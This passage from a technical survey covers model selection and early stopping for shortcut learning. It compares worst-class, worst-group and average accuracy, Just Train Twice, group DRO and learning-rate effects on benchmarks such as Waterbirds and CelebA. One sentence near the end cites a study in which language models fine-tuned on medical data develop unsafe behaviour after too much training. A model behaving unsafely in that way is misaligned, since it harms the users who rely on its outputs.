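| Average accuracy | 95.4% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.0% | 93% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 91.4% | 93% |
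| Worst-group accuracy | 25% | 93% |

A developer who used average or balanced accuracy would pick the shortcut-reliant model. Worst-class accuracy would lead to the better choice, but only by a margin of four waterbirds out of 232.

### What selection without group labels costs

The largest comparison of these scores is part of the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, who trained over 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets. For six of the datasets, they report what happens when each score in turn decides which checkpoint to keep from a training run. They compared the worst-group test accuracy of that checkpoint with the result of an oracle, which picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points each score lost against the oracle. (MIMICNotes is about predicting death from clinical notes, and MetaShift about telling cats from dogs.)

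| Selection score | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
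| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Selecting models by average accuracy lost 15.0 points on average, while selecting by worst-class accuracy lost only 1.8. The losses vary a lot from model to model. Their standard deviation is 24.9 points when selecting by average accuracy on CheXpert. When selecting by worst-class accuracy on CelebA, it is 6.3 points, more than the mean loss. Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose each method's settings. Averaged over the methods, this lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points compared with having group labels for validation.

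These results are stronger evidence about rare classes than about shortcuts. Yang and colleagues classify four of the six datasets as having imbalanced classes, and selecting by average accuracy lost the most on those four. A model that misses much of a rare class can still have high average accuracy, but its worst-class accuracy will be low. They classify only CelebA and MetaShift as having a spurious correlation. MetaShift has no class imbalance, and selecting by worst-class accuracy was only 0.4 points better there than selecting by average accuracy.

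Later papers haven't settled on one score. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) tests average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy as selection scores and uses worst-class accuracy where group labels are missing. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels, so its comparison doesn't show how those methods would perform for a team that has none.

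*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a clear failure of model selection without group labels. In every run, its rule for setting the strength of a correction made the same choice as taking the lowest validation loss. The selected models had 2.1 points higher average accuracy than matched runs that just continued training, but 12.6 points lower worst-group accuracy (uncertainty interval 3.7 to 21.6). The paper concludes that anyone aiming for worst-group accuracy needs group labels or a well-justified substitute.

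By contrast, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) suggests that mean validation accuracy can be enough to select a robust model if the validation data represent the test distribution, as they do in Waterbirds.

### When worst-class accuracy fails

Suppose a share $r$ of a class belongs to its minority group. The accuracy on that class is

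$$A_{\text{class}}=(1-r)\,A_{\text{majority}}+r\,A_{\text{minority}}.$$

Raising the minority group's accuracy from 0% to 100% adds two points to the class accuracy if $r$ is 2%, and 50 points if $r$ is 50%. Worst-class accuracy can therefore expose a shortcut only if the shortcut often points to the wrong label in at least one class.

The next table applies this to a model that uses only the shortcut. The model's accuracy on each class is the share of that class's examples for which the shortcut gives the right label, and its worst-group accuracy is always zero. The first two rows are invented cases with two classes of equal size, and the other rows use the proportions in the training data.

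| Data | Accuracy, class 1 | Accuracy, class 2 | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes split 98/2 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| One class split 50/50, the other 98/2 | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| Waterbirds (landbird, waterbird) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| CXRMultisite (healthy, pneumonia) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| CelebA (not blond, blond) | 48% | 94% | 48% |

Worst-class accuracy is as misleading as average accuracy with the symmetric 98/2 split, but with the asymmetric split one class scores 50%, which is an obvious warning. CelebA is asymmetric because about half of the people who aren't blond are women, so classifying every woman as blond would get about half of the non-blond class wrong. Waterbirds and CXRMultisite are close to symmetric, and neither is among the six datasets in the comparison above.

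Real networks follow the shortcut only partly, which changes how worst-class accuracy works on CelebA. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that standard training classified 89.1% of blond women correctly but only 47.2% of blond men. Weighted by the proportions of men and women in the training set, accuracy is about 87% for the blond class as a whole, compared with 97% for everyone else. Selecting by worst-class accuracy therefore favours models that recognise more blond people. Most of them are women, but a model that predicts "blond" more readily usually gets more of the blond men right too. Worst-class accuracy can therefore pick a good CelebA model, even though a score of 87% doesn't show how badly the model does on blond men.

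The worst group may also lie outside the worst class. In Liu and colleagues' results for standard training on MultiNLI, the worst group is neutral sentence pairs with a negation word, at 67.9% accuracy. These pairs are rare, so accuracy on the neutral class as a whole is about 81%. Accuracy on contradictions is slightly lower, at about 80%. Worst-class accuracy would therefore measure progress on contradictions and would hardly change if accuracy on the worst group fell further.

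### Just Train Twice

Several training methods need no group labels for the training data, which makes them look suitable for teams that have none. Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, is a simple example:

1. Train an ordinary model for $T$ passes over the training data.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong. Call them the error set $E$.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.
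4. Train a second model on the new set in the ordinary way, and use that one.

The second model minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell_i+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. With $\lambda=1$ this is standard training. The developer has to choose $T$, $\lambda$, the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, and Liu and colleagues chose them by the second model's worst-group accuracy on validation data.

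The method assumes that the first model's errors are mostly minority examples. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate when this holds. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in a share $\rho$ of examples, and the first model follows the shortcut except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases, whatever the group. The minority's share of the errors is then

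$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, 72% of the first model's errors are on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong label. If the first model departs from the shortcut in 20% of cases, that share falls to 17%. The method therefore works best when the first model follows the shortcut as closely as possible.

Liu and colleagues' error set on Waterbirds was less pure than the 72%. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but they made up only 19.1% of the set, which implies a total of about 257 photographs. By their figures, roughly another 27% were landbirds on water, and more than half were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model got these wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. Even so, leaving them out lowered worst-group accuracy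 from 86.7% to 80.7%.

Replacing every photograph in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered the result only to 86.0%. The result therefore depends on how many examples of each group the error set contains, not on which ones. With $\lambda=50$, the value that Garg and colleagues give for Waterbirds, waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to about 14% of the training examples.

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets that Liu and colleagues tried. The last column shows a method from Sagawa and colleagues that concentrates on the groups with the highest loss and needs group labels for every training example.

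| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Training with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

### Tuning Just Train Twice

All of these results use settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. Liu and colleagues repeated the selection with average accuracy for their own method and two others, Learning from Failure and CVaR DRO. Learning from Failure trains two models side by side, one of them deliberately biased, and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased model. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of examples with the highest losses, and reselects those examples at every step.

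| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned on average accuracy | Points lost on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 40.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 52.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 28.3 |

Tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker penalty on large weights and more passes over the data. Both make it easier for a network to memorise its minority examples.

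The drop on Waterbirds is odd because its validation set has balanced backgrounds. Liu and colleagues may have weighted each group's validation accuracy by the group's share of the training data, as is usual, which would have removed the benefit of the balanced backgrounds. Their average test accuracies are weighted this way (97.3% for standard training, where a plain average would be about 86%).

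Just Train Twice needs few group labels for tuning. Liu and colleagues tuned it on smaller and smaller parts of the validation sets and measured worst-group test accuracy.

| Part of the validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

(According to the paper's caption, the drop at 1/20 occurs on CelebA, but in the numbers it occurs on Waterbirds.) A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 photographs, of which about 14 would show waterbirds on land. A twentieth would include about seven such photographs. Sampling error is large with so few, so the selection probably worked because good and bad settings had very different scores.

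A team with no group labels does much worse. Puli and colleagues tuned Just Train Twice by worst-group accuracy and, separately, by balanced accuracy. Yang and colleagues tuned it by worst-class accuracy.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Just Train Twice | CivilComments, standard training | CivilComments, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by worst-group accuracy (Puli and colleagues) | 72.8% | 75.2% | 60.1% | 69.9% |
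| Selected by balanced accuracy (Puli and colleagues) | 57.5% | 53.3% | 60.7% | 53.4% |
| Selected by worst-class accuracy (Yang and colleagues) | 57.6% | 48.3% | 63.2% | 51.0% |

In both studies, Just Train Twice without group labels was worse than standard training on these two datasets, so the small average loss that Yang and colleagues report for worst-class accuracy doesn't apply to every method. Just Train Twice is especially sensitive to how the model is selected because $T$ and $\lambda$ determine which groups get more weight. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues got good results when they trained the first model for 40 to 60 passes and worse results with shorter or longer training.

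Just Train Twice needs group labels only for the validation data, not the training data. This saves a lot of labelling, but someone still has to know what the shortcut is to assign those labels.

### Selecting by inferred groups

A team that doesn't know the shortcut can let an algorithm guess the groups, then select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst group. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) argues that this can't work unless the algorithm assumes something about what the groups look like. If any single example could be a group, worst-group accuracy would be zero for every model that makes even one mistake.

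The existing methods make different assumptions:

- The version of D3M without group labels looks at how the model's output on each validation example depends on the training examples. It then splits each class in two, with 35% of the class in the part where the model does worse. If the true minority is 5% of the class, at least six sevenths of that part are majority examples.
- *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) starts from a network pretrained without labels and uses its predictions as a stand-in for the shortcut. This network stays fixed, so the guessed groups don't change while the developer compares models.
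- GEORGE, a method from 2020, clusters the internal values of a network with standard training and selects the checkpoint with the best accuracy on its worst cluster. Garg and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy as 76.2% on Waterbirds and 53.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.3% and 40.3% for standard training.

Garg and colleagues' own method, from June 2026, uses the errors of a briefly trained model, as Just Train Twice does. After one to three passes through the training data, they split each class into an easy group that the model got right and a hard group that it got wrong. They then train the network to assign each image to one of these groups, which also gives its class. The selection score is the lowest validation accuracy among the groups to which the network assigns images. They use this score to choose the settings, the checkpoint and whether to split the groups further, without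 needing group labels.

The hard groups contained many of the minority examples: 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land and 73% of blond men. The models selected this way had a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, slightly higher than Liu and colleagues got when they used group labels for tuning.

Garg and colleagues also checked how well the score tracks true worst-group accuracy over the course of training. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the checkpoints in the same order. The last two columns give the average levels after the first split. (ISIC contains skin lesions, with coloured patches as the shortcut. UMNIST has handwritten digits with very few eights, and CMNIST has digits with colour as the shortcut.)

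| Dataset | Rank correlation | Inferred-group score, validation | True worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| CMNIST | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| ISIC | 0.71 | – | – |
| UMNIST | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

On Waterbirds and CMNIST, the shortcut doesn't predict the label in the validation data, so minority examples are plentiful. If the validation data were as skewed as the Waterbirds training data, even a small share of the landbirds on land, misassigned to the hard group, could outnumber the landbirds on water in that group. The CelebA result is more encouraging because that validation set isn't balanced. However, all five correlations compare checkpoints within training runs, so they are weaker evidence that the score can be used to choose between settings or methods.

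The score is also a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy itself, and is off by 16 points on both CelebA and UMNIST. This is partly because the two measures group images differently. All images in an inferred group have the same predicted class, so the group's accuracy is the share of those predictions that are right. In true worst-group accuracy, the images in a group have the same true label, and the group's accuracy is the share of them that the model classifies correctly, so the two measures can rise together without being equal.

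Garg and colleagues attribute the low correlation on UMNIST to the lack of a strong shortcut. The first model classified many of the rare eights correctly, so they were put in the easy group, and the hard group no longer matched the minority. Standard training reaches a worst-group accuracy of 93.9% on this dataset, so choosing a bad checkpoint does little harm. A core feature that is easy to learn can cause the same mismatch on datasets where a bad choice does more harm, and a team without group labels couldn't detect it.

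### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Group labels make it possible to select models directly by worst-group accuracy, but a model that scores well on this measure can do worse on other things a user needs. The score is also noisy when groups are small. In a simulation with 260 training points, *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that tuning one method on worst-group loss could give a higher worst-group loss than tuning it on total loss.

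Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have higher accuracy on group-balanced data, but lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right. An invented example with 10,000 X-rays, 200 of them from sick patients, shows how this happens. In the example, each model is equally accurate in every group of the same class.

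| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients it detects | 120 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| Healthy patients it clears | 9,604 of 9,800 | 8,820 of 9,800 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Average accuracy | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| Precision of a positive result | 38% | 15% |

Model B finds 50 more sick patients and raises 784 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm, which worst-group accuracy doesn't take into account. Model B could be model A with a lower threshold for a positive result. It would then rely on the same features, so the 25-point gain wouldn't mean that it relies less on shortcuts. A developer can limit this problem by setting a minimum precision before comparing the candidates.

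Another objection is that a shortcut is useful wherever it still holds. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared standard training with Just Train Twice on each group in the Waterbirds dataset.

| Group | Standard training | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 99.2% | 95.4% |
| Landbird on water | 76.1% | 86.8% |
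| Waterbird on land | 76.8% | 87.6% |

Standard training is nearly four points better on the majority groups, and Just Train Twice is nearly eleven points better on the minority groups. Standard training therefore makes fewer mistakes overall if minority examples make up less than about 26% of the photographs the model is used on; they make up 5% of the training data. Worst-group accuracy is the right score for someone who doesn't know the future mix or who cares about each group separately. A user who expects the mix to stay the same and counts every mistake equally is better off with the standard model, even though it uses the shortcut.

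Chen and colleagues propose keeping both models and choosing between them for each part of the new data. They first adjust the models' confidence on held-out data from the original source. Then they sort the new, unlabelled images into clusters of about 50 and use whichever model is more confident on average within each cluster. The method averaged 91.7% accuracy over Waterbirds test sets ranging from all majority to all minority examples, compared with 90.7% for Just Train Twice and 87.2% for standard training. On MultiNLI, where the clusters didn't match the groups, the method was no better than averaging the models' outputs.

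The same procedure can select settings without labels from where the model will be used. Chen and colleagues trained six Just Train Twice models on Waterbirds with different settings. For each test mix, the model that was most often the more confident also had the highest or nearly the highest accuracy. Six models of one method on one dataset are limited evidence, and confidence is a risky guide because a network that relies on the background can confidently misclassify a waterbird on land.

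Chen and colleagues advise against using their method when the shortcut is a protected attribute such as race, gender or age. A model that is more accurate on average because it uses a person's gender may be unacceptable even if the correlation is stable. The shortcut in CelebA, one of their four test datasets, is gender, so this advice would rule out using the method there except as a benchmark.

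## Deciding when to stop training

Checkpoints from a single training run can differ in how much they depend on a shortcut. If training stops very early, the network may have learned only the shortcut. If it runs very long, the network may memorise the few minority examples instead of learning the core feature.

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, longer standard training gave higher accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst test group was 6.7% after one pass through the training data and 60.0% after 300 passes. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% after one pass and 41.1% after 50.

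An invented run shows the second effect. The minority makes up 5% of the validation data, and the developer has saved three checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 96% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Middle | 98% | 45% | 95.4% |
| Late | 99.5% | 30% | 96.0% |

The late checkpoint has the highest average accuracy, while the early one has the highest worst-group accuracy. Stopping training when average accuracy stops improving wouldn't help, because average accuracy is still rising at the end. The middle checkpoint would have the highest average accuracy if the minority made up between 9.1% and 11.8% of the validation set, and the early one would if the minority made up more than 11.8%.

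In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, the late decline was much gentler than this. They also ran standard training with several strengths of the penalty on large weights and kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Worst-group test accuracy was then 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, at most seven points above that of the fully trained models. Stopping at a better time improved standard training only a little, but it made a large difference when they also changed the training objective.

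### Group DRO

Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With $n_g$ training examples in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

This requires a group label for every training example. Calculating every group's loss before each update would be slow, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts the weights as it goes:

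1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw an example $(x,y)$ from it.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. A high loss raises the group's weight.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network with $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, the minority's loss stays 1 higher than the majority's, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. After ten draws from each group, the minority has 73% of the weight, and after thirty it has 95%. In practice the minority's loss falls as its weight grows, which slows the shift. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than with standard training.

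Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods in three regimes. In the first, they trained for 300 passes on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI, long enough for the networks to fit the training data almost perfectly. In the second, they made weight decay, the penalty on large weights, 10,000 times stronger than the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger on CelebA. In the third, they stopped after one pass on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. They fixed these numbers in advance, so their "early stopping" didn't depend on a validation score. A single pass could be enough because all the networks started from pretrained weights.

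| Test accuracy | Standard, average | Group DRO, average | Standard, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long training** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| **Strong weight decay** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
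| **Early stopping** | | | | |
| Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

After long training, the loss is close to zero on every training group, including the worst one, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues use this to explain why group DRO and standard training (ERM) perform similarly in this regime. Their results were similar on CelebA and MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 17 points higher, which this explanation doesn't cover.

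With strong weight decay, the network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Standard training did poorly on minority examples, with 35.7% accuracy on its worst Waterbirds training group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Because weight decay also limits memorisation, these differences also appeared on new images.

Strong weight decay and very early stopping therefore do not remedy shortcuts by themselves. With standard training, both lowered worst-group accuracy on the two image datasets. They helped when the objective also protected the minority, although even then stronger weight decay brought no benefit on MultiNLI.

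Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the group DRO model trained on Waterbirds with strong weight decay, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size, to each group's loss when deciding which group was worst. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by about three points. The developer has to choose $C$ with validation data, because too large a value worsens performance on the large groups.

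A simpler alternative is to draw training examples from every group equally often. When settings and checkpoints were chosen by worst-group validation accuracy, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, below standard training.

Group DRO can tolerate imperfect group labels. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, giving 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training.

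Having too few minority examples is harder to overcome. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to their small datasets, which have eight training images per minority group. It usually corrected the networks more strongly than last-layer retraining but took longer to converge. On one of the symmetric datasets, it raised minority accuracy from near zero to about 50% but lowered accuracy on the majority groups.

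### When average accuracy picks the worst checkpoint

A robust training method doesn't protect a developer who then uses the wrong score to choose a checkpoint. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) tested this with film reviews that a network had to classify as positive or negative. In the paper's BiasedSST dataset, "so ," was added to the start of 95% of the negative reviews and 5% of the positive ones, in both the training and validation data. A classifier that looked only for "so ," would be 95% accurate but misclassify every review that broke the pattern. Standard training produced a classifier close to this, with an average test accuracy of 95.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 2.2%.

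Their own method, parametric DRO (P-DRO), needs no group labels. It trains a second network, the adversary, to give more weight to the kinds of example on which the classifier has a high loss, and the classifier minimises this reweighted loss. They trained for 50 passes with one group of settings and compared several ways of choosing the checkpoint.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Worst-group validation accuracy | Standard deviation |
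|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Minmax | 25.2% | 13.0 |
| Minmax, extreme adversaries excluded | 31.3% | 10.1 |
| The same, storing only the best model so far | 32.2% | 11.2 |
| Highest worst-group accuracy | 51.0% | 5.0 |

All of these models were trained with P-DRO, so the zero in the first row isn't a result for standard training. The runs included checkpoints that got about half of the worst group right, but selecting by average validation error picked checkpoints that got none of it right.

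Minmax reuses the adversaries saved during training. If $L(\theta_t,\psi_s)$ is the validation loss of checkpoint $t$ with the examples weighted by adversary $s$, the rule keeps the checkpoint

$$t^*=\arg\min_t\max_s L(\theta_t,\psi_s).$$

Minmax scores each checkpoint by its highest loss under any adversary. It recovered about 60% of the accuracy available with group labels. That comparison slightly favours the group labels, because the validation score in the last row was also used for selection. *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) later used Minmax for stopping on Waterbirds and CelebA.

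The choice of score mattered much less for choosing settings than for choosing checkpoints. When Michel and colleagues chose among seven combinations of settings, they got a worst-group accuracy of 31.0% using average error and 35.7% using Minmax (with extreme adversaries excluded), with standard deviations of about 12 points.

They also tried standard training on two collections of tweets that people had labelled for abusive language. Each group combined one of these labels with an automatic guess at the tweet's variety of English. On the larger collection (100,000 tweets), using validation group labels to decide when to stop and to choose settings raised worst-group test accuracy from 19.6% to 34.1% but lowered average accuracy from 81.6% to 78.8%. On the smaller one (25,000 tweets), the group labels made no difference to standard training, and P-DRO did worse with them (63.1%) than without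 them (69.1%). Noise from small validation groups may be the reason, but the experiment doesn't show this.

### Ranking checkpoints and ending the run

Early stopping involves two easily confused decisions: when to end the run and which saved checkpoint to keep. A common rule, patience-based stopping, uses one validation score for both. It ends the run when the score hasn't improved for a set number of passes, then keeps the checkpoint with the best score.

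In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared this rule with training for the full planned length and choosing a checkpoint afterwards. They used 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. They didn't test shortcuts or measure accuracy by group, so their results apply to shortcut learning only indirectly.

Each run's shortfall is the gap between the kept checkpoint's test score and the run's best test score, as a share of that best score. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which only one run in twenty exceeds. The macro-F1 score combines precision with the share of each class detected, and counts every class equally.

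| Data and target score | Full run, chosen by validation loss | Full run, chosen by target score | Patience, using validation loss | Patience, using target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, accuracy | 12.5% | 10.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 31.2% | 17.1% | 33.5% | 43.4% |
| Images, accuracy | 18.3% | 1.8% | 18.3% | 3.0% |
| Images, macro-F1 | 21.0% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 2.1% |

After a full run, choosing by the target score was better than choosing by validation loss in all four rows. When patience was used to stop training, choosing by the target score was worse on the tabular data. This may be partly because the patience was only 20 passes in runs of up to 20,000, so a short plateau was enough to end training.

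Worst-group accuracy would probably be even less reliable for deciding when to end a run. In a small validation group, it moves in large steps and can easily stay the same for many passes while the network is still changing. A developer can avoid this problem by completing the run and then ranking the checkpoints by worst-group accuracy.

### Learning rates

The length of a training run is hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate, which can also affect whether the network relies on a shortcut. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that networks trained with larger learning rates depended less on shortcuts. They tested several kinds of network on artificial datasets, including Colored MNIST and the stars and moons, and a vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds.

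In most of these experiments, training continued until the network classified every training example correctly, so the difference wasn't due to some networks failing to fit their data. Barsbey and colleagues also compared large learning rates with changes to batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two other training techniques. They judged each jointly on robustness, use of the core feature and how far the network could be compressed, and large learning rates did as well as or better than the alternatives. Most of their plots rescale the accuracy axis, so they show the direction of the effect much more clearly than its size.

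Their explanation starts early in training, when the network follows the shortcut. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about minority examples. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the data and the network follows only the shortcut, with a margin of $m$ on majority examples and $-m$ on minority examples.

| $m$ | Loss on a majority example | Loss on a minority example | Minority's share of total loss |
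|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 77% |
| 6 | 0.002 | 6.002 | 99% |

As the network grows more confident, the minority examples that contradict the shortcut come to dominate the loss, as if the developer had given them more weight. Barsbey and colleagues argue that the resulting large updates break up the parts of the network that detect the shortcut. A small learning rate produces gentler updates, so the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. As evidence, they report that networks whose minority loss peaked at a larger share of the total were more accurate on data without the shortcut. This is a correlation across learning rates, and they say the explanation is incomplete.

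It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Puli and colleagues, who reduced shortcut learning with losses that discourage large margins. Both results can be right if confident mistakes help early in training and large margins do harm later, but neither study tested this.

The learning rate complicates the comparison of regimes in the group DRO experiments too. When Sagawa and colleagues strengthened weight decay on Waterbirds, they also cut the learning rate a hundredfold to keep training stable, which may explain some of the fall from 60.0% to 21.3% for standard training. Standard training and group DRO can still be compared within each regime, because both used the same learning rate.

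Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high. Barsbey and colleagues stopped increasing the rate when any run diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy. To choose a rate within the stable range, a developer still needs validation data that exposes the shortcut.

### Minority accuracy over long runs

Minority accuracy can also rise very late in training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) shows this in an artificial task. Each input was a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, for 15,000 passes. Every 100 passes, they measured accuracy on examples where the shortcut gave the wrong label.

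When the shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training data, 23 of 30 two-layer networks at some point reached 100% accuracy on examples where the two disagreed. None of the 30 did when the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time. One-layer networks trained with strong shortcuts averaged near zero on these examples throughout training. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a larger network has fitted the majority of examples, where the shortcut works, they contribute almost no loss, so the minority drives further learning.

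Memorisation would lead one to expect the opposite. The training data contained about 1,600 minority examples, whereas Waterbirds has only 56 waterbirds on land, and the numbers had none of the incidental detail of a photograph. The result shows that late recovery is possible, but it does not show that developers should expect it with images. Patience-based stopping could prevent such a recovery, because performance on a validation set containing only majority examples would reach its ceiling early, and the rule could then end the run.

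A recovery doesn't always last. With weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 networks reached 100%, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly following the shortcut. A developer with a suitable validation set could have kept a good checkpoint from all 21 runs, but only six by keeping the final checkpoint.

Methods that act on a partly trained network, such as Just Train Twice, are also sensitive to timing. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a correction that begins after a set number of passes of standard training. Worst-group accuracy was 80.9% when the correction began after 40 passes, 73.7% when it began after 50, and 64.0% without it.

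Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids this problem by looking for minority examples after training has finished. By then the network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, so errors and losses no longer separate the groups. But its predictions on memorised examples depend on details that are easy to disturb. Kumar changes every input in the same fixed way and checks which predictions flip. Predictions for minority examples flip far more often. The procedure itself needs no group labels. Rebalancing the Waterbirds training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true group labels.

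Studies of other kinds of failure have found a similar dependence on training time. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025), graph neural networks became more accurate under deliberate attack as training continued, then less accurate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used a separate test of behaviour to find a safe stopping point for language models fine-tuned on medical data. For 11 of the 12 models, the last safe checkpoint was between the first and fourth, and the other had no safe checkpoint. Validation loss didn't capture the change in behaviour. Neither study tested shortcuts, but both show that a property that the selection score doesn't measure can get worse while training appears to go well.

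### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

A team that knows the shortcut and has some group labels can proceed as follows:

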